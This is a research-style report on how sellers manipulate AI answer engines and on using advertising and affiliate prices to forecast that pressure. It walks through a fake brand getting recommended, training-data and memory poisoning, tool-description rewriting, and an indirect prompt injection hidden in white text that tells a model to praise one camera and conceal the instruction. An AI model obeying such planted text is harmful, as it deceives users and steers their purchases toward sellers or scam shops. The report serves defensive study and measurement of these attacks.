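# Using Economic Incentives to Forecast Attacks on AI Systems and Set Robustness Spending

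## What does it mean to manipulate an AI system's answer for money?

An answer engine is an AI system that searches the web and writes one answer from the pages it finds. Examples include ChatGPT with search and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary results. Many people now ask these systems what to buy, and a product that appears in the answer can win customers its seller would otherwise have had to reach through advertising. So sellers, marketing agencies and some criminals write text to change the answers.

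Deana Burke, a marketer, tried it in July 2026 with a deodorant that did not exist. She bought the domain Morrowen.com for $11.25, spent about an hour building a three-page site for a "natural deodorant" for sensitive skin, and published one post on the newsletter platform Substack. She wrote no fake reviews and paid for no press coverage. Three weeks later, according to *Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work*, a report in the trade outlet it-daily, ChatGPT with web search put Morrowen first in all four answers to questions about skin irritation from baking soda and magnesium. In one of them it ranked above a real brand with clinical studies behind it. Morrowen never came up in 13 broader queries, such as requests for the "best" deodorant, and it never came up with web search switched off. Claude and Gemini did not name it at all. (MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant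 Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) credits other models with the recommendation too, but the more detailed account has only ChatGPT making it.)

### How outside text reaches the answer

The pattern in Burke's results makes more sense with the machinery in view. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, set out a workflow that still describes most answer engines in outline:

1. The user asks a question, and a language model rewrites it as several simpler search queries.
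2. A search engine looks for pages that match those queries and returns a ranked list.
3. The system copies text from the top few pages into the model's context, which is the text the model works from while it writes. The user's question and the operator's instructions sit in the same context.
4. The model writes a single reply and attaches citations to some of its sentences.

Step 2 has a hard cutoff. If the system keeps five pages, the sixth has no influence on the answer, however good it is. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* that a small change in a page's retrieval score can cause a large jump in its visibility. They also reworded 30 questions and put both versions to seven OpenAI and Gemini models. On the Gemini models, every rewording changed the set of websites that the answer cited. The cutoff probably explains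 why Morrowen did so well on narrow questions and so badly on broad ones. Few pages compare magnesium with baking soda for irritated skin, while many compete for "best deodorant".

Retrieved pages are the route that matters most for sellers today, but outside text can get in by others.

Training data is the slowest route. A company can spread articles and forum posts across the web, hoping that a future model will learn to associate a question with its product. CUHK Business School describes this strategy in an article on AI and marketing. The *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) covers a more hostile version called virtual prompt injection, in which an attacker plants training examples that make the model behave in a chosen way later, with no instruction present when the user asks. Burke's brand vanished when she turned search off, so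 it had come from retrieval, not training.

Some assistants also keep a memory between conversations. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) notes that malicious text could get an assistant to copy it into that memory, where it could affect later sessions long after the user had left the page it came from.

Tool descriptions are the least visible route to manipulating an assistant's answer. An assistant that can call outside services, such as a flight search or a news feed, chooses among them by reading the descriptions their providers wrote. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) found in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* that a provider could raise its chance of selection by rewriting its description. In their tests, wild exaggeration worked but mild praise did not.

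### From marketing to injected instructions

Web advertisers usually pay a cost per click (CPC), the price of each click on an advertisement, and the label "sponsored" marks the advertisement as paid. Affiliate marketing is less direct. A merchant pays a commission to a site that sent it a buyer. *The 6 Best Deodorants (2026)* (Phares, 2026), a buying guide on Fortune's website, carries the usual notice that the publisher may earn revenue from the links. An affiliate benefits when an answer engine sends readers to its page, because it earns a commission whichever deodorant they buy.

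Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing web content so that it ranks higher in search results. Search companies recommend some practices, such as using descriptive web addresses and adding text labels to images. They forbid others, which practitioners call "black-hat", such as stuffing a page with keywords or building networks of sites that exist only to link to one another.

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) aims instead to make answer engines mention, cite or recommend the content. Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term and intended GEO to help website owners, who stood to lose visitors once engines answered questions without sending anyone to their sites. They tested nine kinds of rewriting, including adding statistics, adding quotations, citing sources and adopting a more authoritative tone, and reported visibility gains of up to 40%. They measured visibility as roughly the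 share of the answer's words that are in sentences citing the page, with later sentences counting for less. Success in GEO is therefore a matter of degree, and a seller can gain without coming first.

There is now a commercial market for this kind of manipulation. Wen and colleagues give the example of a user, Alice, who asks ChatGPT for the best office chair, and a retailer, ErgoChair, which hires a GEO firm to get its chairs into the answer. Part of the firm's text resembles the questions that people like Alice ask, so that the search step retrieves it. The rest argues for the chair, so that the model ranks it well once the text is in the context. GEO firms write many variants to match different phrasings of the question, and post them on the client's own pages and on outside sites that answer engines often cite, such as Reddit.

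The next step is to publish content that misrepresents who wrote it. The CUHK article gives the example of a brand that covertly publishes a "top 10" list favouring its own products, or plants a question on a forum. Fake reviews also misrepresent their authors. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reviews Deceive Consumers and Undermine Online Trust* (2023) reports that language models had already made them nearly indistinguishable from real ones, and that Amazon had taken people selling them to court. Manipulating an AI system's answer does not require a campaign. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes how he got ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews to repeat a claim he had invented.

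The most extreme method is indirect prompt injection, which places text in a page, email or document that an AI system reads and may follow as an instruction. It works because the model receives instructions and data in one stream of words and has no reliable way to separate them. Greshake and colleagues named the technique in 2023 and listed undisclosed advertising among its uses. Nestaas and colleagues built a commercial example, a page for a made-up camera with one plain sentence of visible description. Below it, in tiny white letters on a white background, was an instruction to call this camera the best, mention no other, and not reveal the instruction.

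### Why the line is in dispute

Hardly anyone defends hidden instructions or fabricated reviews, but people disagree about milder tactics. *SafeGEO* (2026), a study of recommendation agents, takes a side in this disagreement by putting both changes to a product page's content and commands embedded in the page into one taxonomy of attacks.

Wen and colleagues use truth to distinguish benign from malicious optimisers, both of whom seek visibility. The benign optimiser makes accurate facts clearer and easier to find, while the malicious one adds invented statistics, fake endorsements or injected commands. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, use intent instead. A rewritten page that they class as an attack need not contain a false statement or an instruction; it only fits the engine's preferences better than rival pages do. A factually accurate page that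 its owner rewrites to steer the answer is therefore benign by Wen and colleagues' test but can count as manipulation by Li and colleagues'. However, no filter can observe intent, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the features in question (statistics, citations, an authoritative tone) are also features of good pages.

It is easier to check whether a GEO method produces true claims. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used five published GEO methods to rewrite product pages for 80 fictional brands, then ran a verifier that compared the numbers in each description with the product's specifications. It flagged all 80 descriptions from the "add statistics" method and only 6 of the 320 from the other four, apparently because a language model told to add figures will make them up if it has none. Adding statistics is one of the techniques that Aggarwal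 and colleagues offered to honest website owners.

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and Jin, 2026) tries to detect the persuasion itself. It scores product text for authority, social proof, scarcity, comparison with rivals and purposeful storytelling, and treats a suspicious pattern of these as a sign of ranking manipulation. Most sales copy has several of these features, yet the detector wrongly flagged only 1.2% of ordinary text, which suggests that heavy optimisation leaves a recognisable trace. However, all the attacks in that test came from one method, and a seller who knew about the detector would write differently.

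Nestaas and colleagues leave the question open, and their example shows why. If people search for "the best and cheapest smartphone", an AI system is likely to recommend a shop that claims to sell the best and cheapest smartphones. Matching the words of the query is good practice in ordinary SEO, and shops have always made such boasts.

The number of attacks depends on the definition used. Under the intent test, a large part of the commercial web now consists of attempts at manipulation, while under the narrowest test only pages with injected instructions count. Two careful measurements could therefore differ by a large factor, so a forecast is meaningless until the forecaster states the counting rule.

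### Attempts, successes and harm

*Attack pressure* is the number of manipulation attempts, successful or not, aimed at a system or a class of queries in a given period. *Attack success rate* is the share of those attempts that change the system's output as the attacker wanted. *Severity* is the harm one successful attack does to users and others, regardless of what the attacker earns from it.

The same pressure can change one model's answer to a shopping query but not another's. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all access Burke's site, so they faced the same pressure, but only ChatGPT named the invented brand. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a similar split over another invented company. Six of nine models recommended it in nearly every run, while Claude Fable 5 consistently left it out.

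The British retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and lost its website, and scammers put up convincing copies of it. Futurism reports that ChatGPT recommended such sites to people who asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags. Like Burke, the scammers got a place in a shopping answer, but they can do more harm than wasting a few minutes of someone's time, as happens to a person who goes looking for Morrowen. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* warns that customers of the fake shops risk fraud and stolen payment details.

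Expected harm over the period is pressure times success rate times average severity. To illustrate with invented figures, a thousand deodorant pages that succeed 2% of the time and cost users $10 per success do $200 of harm. Ten fake shops that succeed half the time and cost users $400 per success do $2,000 of harm, which is ten times as much with a hundredth of the pressure.

### When an attempt pays

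A seller who cares only about money should make an attempt when

p × G > c

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success and c is the cost of the attempt. If p = 0.05, G = $2,000 and c = $60, the attempt brings in $100 on average for an outlay of $60, and it pays. Any expected penalty, such as a fine or a ban from search results, belongs on the right-hand side with c. The *attacker's expected payoff* is the left side minus the right.

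Dividing by G gives p > c/G. We call c/G the *deterrence threshold*, the success rate below which an attempt costs more than it is expected to earn. In the example it is 3%. If G were ten times larger, the threshold would be 0.3%, so a defence that deters attacks on a query with little money at stake may fail to deter them on a lucrative one.

The condition is simple, but real cases complicate it in several ways. One is that c can be very small. Burke's was $11.25 and about an hour of work. Greshake and colleagues remarked in 2023 that prompt injection takes less skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning, and Li and colleagues observe that automated tools keep lowering the cost of GEO. When c is this low, almost any query from a potential buyer meets the condition. G might then be of little use for predicting whether anyone tries, and more useful for predicting how many people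 do.

A public page can also reach every answer engine at once. The seller pays c once and adds up the expected gains from all the engines, so the condition becomes p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … > c, with one term for each engine. A developer can push its own p close to zero and still see the same number of attempts, because the expected gains from the other engines made the page worth writing. In Burke's experiment, Claude and Gemini ignored her brand, but this did not reduce the attempts they faced.

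Rivals also complicate G. When Nestaas and colleagues tested attacks by several competing products on the same search engine, each product was recommended more often if it attacked than if it didn't, but all of them were recommended less often than when none attacked. A seller in that position may attack just to avoid falling behind.

Outsiders cannot see G directly, but they can see what advertisers pay per click, what merchants pay affiliates, and what companies spend on SEO and GEO, all of which should move with G. Can those prices predict how many attempts an answer engine will face, and on which queries? If they can, should spending on robustness follow them? The fake deodorant and the fake handbag shop are reasons to doubt that it should, because G measures what the attacker gains, while severity measures what other people lose.

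## How can the market value of an AI recommendation be measured?

Each price that outsiders can see reflects only part of G, the gain from a successful attempt. The prices can also differ widely. In the example below, the same recommendation is worth $4,000 a month by one method and $1,500 by another.

### What advertisers pay for a click

Search engines sell advertising by auction, usually some version of a second-price auction, in which the winner pays just over the runner-up's bid. If one shop expects to make $9 from a visitor and its nearest rival expects to make $6, the first shop wins and pays about $6. The winner therefore thought the click was worth at least the cost per click (CPC). CPC also varies from query to query and comes from advertisers spending their own money, so it is the most useful of these prices for comparing queries.

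Cost per click (CPC) probably understates what an AI recommendation is worth, because a recommendation can persuade someone who never clicks, and it carries no "sponsored" label to make readers wary. CPC can also overstate the value, because some people who click on an advertisement would have found the shop anyway. This is often the case when a shop buys advertisements on searches for its own name.

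Total spending on search advertising is easier to find than the prices of individual placements. The *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), produced by the trade body IAB with the accounting firm PwC, puts US search advertising at $114.2 billion in 2025, up 11.0% from 2024 and equal to 38.8% of all internet advertising. This total is good evidence that a place in front of searchers is worth a great deal, but a forecaster can't use it to determine which places are valuable. It also leaves out the value of unpaid clicks, and GEO is used to gain unpaid places.

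### Advertising inside AI answers

Since February 2026, OpenAI has sold advertisements that appear below ChatGPT's answers, so a seller can buy a position close to the one a manipulator tries to get for free. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Now Offer CPC Bidding Between $3 And $5* (2026) reports that the price of a thousand views fell from $60 at launch to as low as $25, and that OpenAI then began offering per-click pricing. OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, now recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Prices seem to vary a lot by subject. Top Growth Marketing's *How Much Do ChatGPT Ads Cost in 2026?* (2026) gives $3 to $5 for most online shopping and $8 to $25 for finance, legal services and business software, but this is one agency's estimate.

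ChatGPT's advertising revenue has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced an annualised rate (recent revenue scaled up to twelve months) of $1 billion on 31 August. OpenAI's finance chief put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The lower figure is safer to use. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in the autumn, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

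Even so, advertising revenue understates ChatGPT's importance as a target. OpenAI claimed in November that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google, but its advertising revenue, even at the Cyber Monday rate, is less than 3% of what advertisers spent on search in the United States alone in 2025. The advertising business is under a year old, and OpenAI shows no advertisements to subscribers on its Plus, Pro and business plans or to users it identifies as under 18. It also tries to keep advertisements out of sensitive conversations, so questions there have no advertising price, however much a manipulator might gain from the answers.

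Google's AI answers are harder to value separately. Search companies sell this space through their existing advertising systems, as IAB notes, so the revenue is part of the $114.2 billion. Outsiders can count the advertisements, however. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports counts for five shopping categories. A count shows where sellers compete but not how much they pay, so a category with many cheap advertisements could be worth less than one with a few expensive ones.

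Paid and unpaid exposure can also differ for a single seller. Amazon buys advertisements in ChatGPT while blocking OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for it. The chatbot still finds other ways to show Amazon's products and deals, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers*. Amazon's advertising bill would not measure the value of that unpaid exposure.

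### Affiliate commissions

A commission is more closely tied to the sale than a click is. If the manipulator is an affiliate, the commission is also exactly what it earns from each buyer. These commissions are why affiliate links attract spam. Confino (2024) explains in *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen* that getting a page full of affiliate links to the top of Google can be lucrative even if the products are worthless.

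An affiliate commission usually understates what a recommendation is worth to the merchant. A merchant would not normally pay a $40 commission on a sale that earned it less than $40, and a satisfied customer may buy again without the affiliate's help. The commission overstates the value if the customer was going to buy anyway and the affiliate only supplied the last link they clicked.

Commissions vary by product and contract, but sales data give a rough idea of their size. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) studied 973 online shops. From February to August 2025, affiliates sent these shops 42.5 million visits, which produced $152.6 million in sales, or about $3.59 per visit. If merchants paid an 8% commission (a hypothetical but plausible rate), the affiliates made about 29 cents per visit and $12 million in total. Those 29 cents are far below the $3 to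 $5 that OpenAI suggests advertisers bid for one click. An affiliate and an advertiser can therefore value the same visitor very differently, so a forecaster needs to know which of them is likely to be manipulating the AI's recommendations.

### Do visitors from AI buy more?

People in the GEO business often say that visitors from AI systems are unusually valuable. PPC Land (2026) repeats two of the best-known figures. Ahrefs found that AI visitors converted at 23 times the rate of search visitors, and Semrush found them worth 4.4 times as much. Both companies sell tools for search marketing. Kaiser and Schulze list other industry results that also favor AI visitors. Seer Interactive reported a conversion rate of 15.9%, against 1.8% for unpaid search, while ThoughtMetric reported a much smaller gap of 6.7% against 3.9%.

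Their own study, however, found that visitors from ChatGPT were more likely to buy than visitors from only one other channel, paid advertising on social media. The study used a year of the shops' Google Analytics data, covering more than 50,000 purchases by visitors from ChatGPT and 164 million by visitors from other channels. It compared channels within the same website, type of device and month, so that a shop with unusually keen customers would not distort the result. Visitors from unpaid search were 13% more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT, and visitors from affiliates were 86% more likely.

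The unadjusted totals for the main six-month period are modest too. About 1.07% of visits from ChatGPT ended in a purchase, with an average order of $137, so each visit brought in $1.47 on average. Visits from unpaid search brought in $1.82, and visits from paid search brought in $2.09.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things as conversions. Ahrefs counted signups, which take much less commitment than buying an espresso machine. The websites differ too, since a software company may attract the people who use AI most skilfully, while an average over 973 shops includes many sellers of simple products. Kaiser and Schulze's data also have a weakness, because they credit each purchase to the last link the buyer followed. Someone who picks a product in ChatGPT and then types the shop's address counts as a direct visitor. This understates ChatGPT's contribution, but it should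 affect the vendors' figures in much the same way, so it does not explain why theirs are so much higher.

The gap between ChatGPT and unpaid search is small and disappeared in several of Kaiser and Schulze's robustness checks. In mid-2025, visitors from ChatGPT seem to have bought about as often as visitors from search, or slightly less. Their conversion rate was rising, though their orders were getting smaller, and in three of the four trend models ChatGPT approached unpaid search within a year but didn't catch up. A forecaster at the end of 2026 might reasonably assume rough parity, and has no good reason to multiply by 4.4, let alone 23.

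The average also combines product categories with different results. ChatGPT did better in those where buyers have a lot to compare. In Frankfurt School's *Where ChatGPT already works in online shopping* (2026), study co-author Christian Schulze says the chatbot's value for simple purchases is currently limited. Two queries with the same CPC could therefore be worth different amounts to someone manipulating AI answers.

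The advertising prices look high given the conversion data. A shop that paid $3 a click and sold to 1.07% of the people who clicked would spend about $280 to get an order worth $137. Part of the gap arises because $3 is a suggested ceiling and not the price paid. The winning bidders also probably have better margins than the average shop, and people who click on advertisements may behave differently from those who follow unpaid links. But some advertisers may be experimenting, and prices in a market this new reflect buyers' hopes as much as their results. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) mentions agencies that were complaining about the advertisements' performance days before OpenAI's announcement.

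### What companies spend on SEO

SEO spending looks like an even better measure, because it buys unpaid places. Unfortunately, the standard figures for it are bad.

Confino's estimate in Fortune, that SEO was a $76 billion business in 2023, is typical. He credits it to the market research firm IBISWorld. IBISWorld's catalogue has no SEO industry, but it has one called "SEO and Internet Marketing Consultants", which covers only the United States and includes much more than SEO. *SEO & Internet Marketing Consultants in the US Industry Data and Analysis* (Diment, 2025) lists banner and video advertisements among the industry's products.

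The estimate also varies between editions. A catalogue entry for an earlier edition, *SEO & Internet Marketing Consultants in the US*, gives $79.8 billion for 2023. Diment's edition gives $102.2 billion for 2024 after growth of 13.9%, which implies about $90 billion for 2023. So there are at least three estimates for 2023, and all seem to come from the same firm.

Most of IBISWorld's $102.2 billion probably went on kinds of marketing other than SEO. IAB's figures imply that advertisers spent $102.8 billion on US search advertising in 2024. If IBISWorld's total were all SEO, companies would have paid consultants about as much for unpaid rankings as they paid search engines for all their ads.

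Other estimates don't make the figure more credible. Fortune (2023) put the worldwide SEO industry at $68.1 billion in 2022, which is less than IBISWorld's total for the United States alone. Borrell Associates, a firm that forecasts local advertising, estimated American spending at $65.26 billion in 2016 and forecast $79.27 billion for 2020, according to MediaPost's *Companies Will Spend $65 Billion On SEO In 2016* (2016). *Forecast says SEO-related spending will be worth $80 billion by 2020* (Sterling, 2016) explains that Borrell estimated a broad category called "online marketing support" and assigned 87.5% of it to SEO. Sterling warned readers that such massive numbers might cause some scepticism.

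Borrell's $79 billion and IBISWorld's $80 billion match by coincidence, since they measure different things by different methods. Both probably overstate what companies pay outsiders for SEO, but IBISWorld's figure leaves out the in-house SEO staff that most larger companies have. The two figures establish little more than that American companies spend billions of dollars a year on SEO, possibly tens of billions. Even a perfect national total would not show which queries the money was spent on.

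### What companies spend on GEO

GEO services have list prices, at least in China. *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古廿, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes packages priced from 9.9 yuan (less than $2) to several thousand yuan. Sellers promise a place in the recommendations of Chinese assistants such as Doubao, Kimi and DeepSeek, often in the top three and sometimes within a week.

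These promises are worth much less than they sound. A moving company paid several thousand yuan, opened the social media accounts it was told to and published articles for nearly a month, but it got no ranking and then had trouble getting a refund. A logistics company founded in 2024 discovered that its provider had mass-produced articles celebrating the company's tenth anniversary and describing a factory it did not have.

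A GEO price such as 9.9 yuan is mostly evidence about c, the cost of an attempt, rather than the value of a recommendation. When software can write a dozen promotional articles in a few minutes, competing providers will push the price of a basic package down to almost nothing, whatever the client sells. The expensive packages are somewhat better evidence about G, since a company that pays several thousand yuan presumably expects to get more than that back. That expectation can be wrong, as it was for the moving company.

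A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by PPC Land, found businesses in the United States paying "substantial sums" to influence chatbots, but the summary gives no prices. One firm places a flattering statement about each client on at least ten websites, usually those of its other clients. Its customers include makers of hot tubs and industrial fittings, so demand for GEO extends beyond well-known consumer markets.

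The evidence that spending on GEO pays off is mixed. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) compared one website's optimised pages with pages left alone, to separate the effect of GEO from the growth of ChatGPT. Visits from ChatGPT to the optimised pages rose 1.8 to 2.3 times. That is a large effect on a small base, since ChatGPT supplied under 0.2% of all visits to the shops in Kaiser and Schulze's data. The founder of Lorelight, a tool for tracking brands in AI answers, closed it in October 2025 after concluding that the brands AI systems favoured had simply done ordinary SEO and brand-building well.

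Venture funding is the weakest proxy because it reflects the profits investors expect software companies to make, not what anyone gains from being recommended. Profound raised $20 million and then $35 million in 2025, Evertune raised $4 million in 2024 and $15 million in 2025, and Azoma raised $4 million, for a total of $78 million. All three help brands monitor and influence what AI systems write about them, so the expected profits include some from monitoring, which doesn't manipulate those systems. The funding does show that some well-informed people expect demand for GEO to grow.

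### Why rivals' spending is evidence about the prize

There is still a good theoretical reason to want better data on SEO and GEO spending. When several sellers compete for one place, they may together spend a large part of what it is worth, so their total spending indicates its value.

The standard model of this is due to the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose a place is worth V to whoever gets it, and a seller's chance of getting it equals its share of everyone's spending. A seller that spends x while its rivals together spend S expects to make

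V × x/(x + S) − x

The seller should keep spending until another dollar brings in only a dollar, which happens when V × S/(x + S)² = 1. If there are n identical sellers, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n.

If a place is worth $4,000 a month, two rivals would spend $1,000 each, for a total of $2,000, or half its value. Ten rivals would spend $360 each, for a total of $3,600. A forecaster can also estimate the value from the spending. If five similar sellers together spend $3,200 a month on a query, the place is worth about $4,000 a month to each of them.

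The model assumes that the sellers are evenly matched. If the place is worth $4,000 to one seller and $1,000 to the other, total spending falls to $800, because the weaker seller mostly gives up and the stronger one no longer has to try very hard. Low spending can therefore mean that the prize is small or that one seller is already likely to win it. Spending can also exceed the prize when sellers overestimate their chances, and the many offers of guaranteed top-three placements encourage them to do so. Some of the money also buys a clearer website, which has value even if no AI system reads it.

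### One recommendation, valued two ways

Suppose people ask an answer engine 50,000 questions a month about some product. A seller that raises its chance of being recommended by 10 percentage points gets 5,000 extra recommendations a month.

The first method is to value the resulting sales. If 2% of the people who see the recommendation buy, and each sale earns a $40 commission, the extra recommendations are worth 5,000 × 0.02 × $40 = $4,000.

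Advertising prices provide another estimate. If 5% of 5,000 people click and advertisers pay $6 per click, the same exposure would cost 5,000 × 0.05 × $6 = $1,500.

The $2,500 gap comes from the assumptions about what people do after reading. In the second method, 250 people click. An advertiser that earns $40 a sale and pays $6 a click breaks even if 15% of them buy, which is 37.5 sales. The first method has 100 sales, and the gap is the value of the other 62.5, which are not reflected in the click price. Those could be sales to readers who went straight to a shop without clicking, or they could be an error, because 2% may be too high.

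The 5% also needs checking. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked American households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The 5.4% is close to the 5% but is weak evidence about shoppers, because the sessions covered everything people do with ChatGPT and the visits went to any website, not to one recommended seller. Kaiser and Schulze cite an estimate that only 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations involve products people can buy.

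ChatGPT's advertising prices suggest a rate below 5% for advertisements. If advertisers get about the same value from paying $25 to $60 per thousand views as from paying $3 to $5 per click, then between 0.5% and 2% of viewers click. At 1%, the second method gives $300 instead of $1,500. An unpaid recommendation inside the answer probably does better than an advertisement below it, but the 5% rate is not established.

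The $4,000 figure is too high for an affiliate, which earns its commission only when the buyer arrives through its link. If 250 people click and 1.07% of them buy, the rate implied by Kaiser and Schulze's data, the affiliate makes about 2.7 sales and earns $107. The $4,000 could be right for a merchant, who makes $40 on each sale however the customer arrives.

The last column of the table shows how much this matters by giving the deterrence threshold, c/G, for an attempt that costs $60 and works for one month.

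| Whose gain, and how measured | Calculation | Value per month | Deterrence threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merchant, all sales | 5,000 × 2% × $40 | $4,000 | 1.5% |
| Price of the same clicks as advertising | 5,000 × 5% × $6 | $1,500 | 4% |
| Affiliate, sales through its link only | 250 × 1.07% × $40 | $107 | 56% |

A defence that let one attempt in ten succeed would deter the affiliate but not the merchant. The share of buyers who click and the share of clickers who buy both differ between products. These methods are therefore wrong by different multiples on different queries, and may not rank queries correctly by value.

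### When an AI agent does the buying

All the click-based measures assume that a person reads the answer and then visits another site, which is becoming less true. IAB reports that platforms are building checkout and product feeds into AI assistants. It quotes its chief executive, David Cohen, asking about cases where an agent shops for someone, "who exactly is the target? The human or the agent?"

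Advertising prices are already becoming more closely tied to purchases. OpenAI lets advertisers choose whether to aim for views, clicks or conversions, according to its billing guide. One conversion option, oCPC, still charges for clicks but aims for a purchase or another event the advertiser chooses. The Keyword, a trade site, describes a pilot in which the advertiser pays only when the user completes an action such as a purchase. Such a price would be much closer to G than a CPC is, because it would not depend on guesses about how many visitors buy.

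In the example, suppose users let an agent buy the product, and it makes exactly the purchases they would have made themselves. The 10-point advantage still produces 100 sales and a $4,000 gain for the seller, but its value by the second method drops to zero because nobody clicks.

The gain could also grow if people have agents buy for them, because someone who tells an agent to order an office chair is more likely to buy one than someone who asks which is best and may only be curious. If 20% of the 50,000 requests ended in a purchase instead of 2%, the same advantage would be worth $40,000 a month, and the deterrence threshold for a $60 attempt would fall to 0.15%. First place would also matter more, because a person can read about three chairs and choose the third, while an agent told to buy one chair would buy only its top choice.

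## Did higher profits bring more manipulation in web search and online reviews?

People were manipulating search results and online reviews for money long before answer engines existed, and researchers have compared some of that manipulation with what it paid. Two of the most useful studies, published in 2010 and 2011, share an author, the computer scientist Tyler Moore. Their results look contradictory, because abuse was more common where the cost per click (CPC) was higher in the 2010 study but less common in the 2011 study.

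### Misspelled web addresses

Typosquatting means registering a misspelling of a popular web address, such as facebok.com, to catch people who type it by mistake. In *Measuring the Perpetrators and Funders of Typosquatting*, Moore and Edelman looked up plausible one- and two-letter misspellings of 3,264 popular .com addresses in the public list of registered .com names and found 1.9 million matches. Some of these were ordinary names that happened to resemble a popular one, so they checked 2,195 matches by hand and used the error rates to adjust the total. They estimated that there were about 938,000 typosquatting domains, with a 95% confidence interval of 711,000 to 1.24 million.

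Most of these domains earned money from advertising. The researchers' crawler visited 285,000 of them, and 80% of those it could classify showed pay-per-click advertisements. On wwwexpendia.com, for example, the top advertisement was for Expedia. If a visitor clicked it, Expedia paid for a customer who was already trying to reach its site. Another 2,697 domains redirected visitors through an affiliate network to the shop they wanted, so that the squatter could claim a commission.

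Moore and Edelman tested whether typosquatters preferred lucrative subjects, using 1,075 popular sites that the web-ranking service Alexa had sorted into 15 categories. After adjusting for each site's popularity and the number of categories that listed it, they found that the average shopping site had 143 more misspelled versions than the average science site. They then compared these category differences with an index of Google's advertising prices for each category's most common keywords. Categories with higher prices tended to have more typosquatting.

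Moore and Edelman interpret this as evidence that high click prices encourage people to register misspellings. It probably is, given how most of the domains make their money. But the plot has only 15 points, and they give no coefficient for price, so it establishes an association and not a cause. Shopping sites could also attract squatters for other reasons, such as having more visitors who type the address by hand. The data may also reflect few independent decisions, because five advertising accounts covered 63% of the domains whose Google account the researchers could identify. Edelman disclosed that he was co-counsel in a lawsuit seeking to hold Google liable for advertisements on such domains, which gave him a stake in the conclusion.

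The study's great advantage is that it counts registered domains. A squatter needs nobody's approval to register one, and it appears in the public list even if no one ever visits it, so the estimate is close to a measure of attack pressure. It is imperfect because companies had registered about 4% of the classified domains themselves to protect their names, and trademark owners had already forced squatters to give up others. But trademark owners had brought only about 45,000 arbitration cases in a decade, less than 5% of the number of typosquatting domains still active, so these removals could hardly have reversed the pattern.

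### Trending searches

When news breaks, many people suddenly search for words that few had searched for the day before. In *Fashion Crimes*, Moore, Leontiadis and Christin (2011) studied people who exploit these bursts. From July 2010 to April 2011, they collected Google's list of trending searches every hour, ran the searches on Google and Yahoo every four hours, and examined the pages that came up.

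They looked for two kinds of abuse: malware, which they identified with Google's blacklist of dangerous pages, and sites that existed only to show advertisements, usually with a little text copied from elsewhere.

Malware appeared in the results for 30% of terms with a CPC below 10 cents, but for only 8.8% of terms with a CPC above $1. Popular terms tend to be more expensive, so the researchers used a regression to separate popularity from price. Among equally popular terms, a $1 higher CPC was associated with 40% lower odds of malware. A 40% drop in odds is a smaller percentage drop in probability. If 20% of terms at one price had malware, about 13% would have it at a price $1 higher.

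A $1 higher CPC was associated with a 0.9 percentage point lower share of the top ten results for the advertising sites, a reduction of about 13% from their average share of 6.6%.

The malware result is not very surprising, because someone who infects computers earns nothing from the search term's advertising price. The result for advertising sites is much harder to explain, because these sites usually show ads related to the visitor's search, so they should earn more from expensive terms and try harder to appear for them. Moore and colleagues call this finding "quite unexpected".

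| | Moore and Edelman | Moore and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they counted | Registered domains, whether or not anyone visited them | Abusive pages that reached the search results |
| What they compared | 15 categories of website | Thousands of search terms |
| What went with a higher CPC | More misspelled domains | Less malware and fewer advertising sites |
| Main obstacle for the abuser | Complaints from trademark owners, after registration | The search engine's ranking and competing pages, before anyone sees the page |

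### Attempts and surviving abuse

Moore and colleagues suggest that legitimate competition is stronger on terms that advertisers pay well for, where a page has to outrank companies that also want those visitors and can afford good websites. They also think search engines are better at removing advertising sites from these results. They found this encouraging because 81% of the advertising sites carried Google's own advertisements, and Google gave up some income whenever it removed one of those.

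If they are right, the two studies don't conflict. The number of abusive pages in the search results is attack pressure times attack success rate, and a higher CPC can raise the first while lowering the second. Suppose a cheap term attracts 100 attempts and 6% reach the results, while an expensive term attracts 400 and 1% do. A researcher would find six abusive pages on the cheap term and four on the expensive one, and might conclude that manipulators prefer cheap terms, even though the expensive term attracted four times as many attempts.

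More generally, suppose attempts are proportional to CPC^a and the success rate is proportional to CPC^(−b). Visible abuse is then proportional to CPC^(a − b). A regression of visible abuse on CPC can estimate a − b, but forecasting attack pressure requires a.

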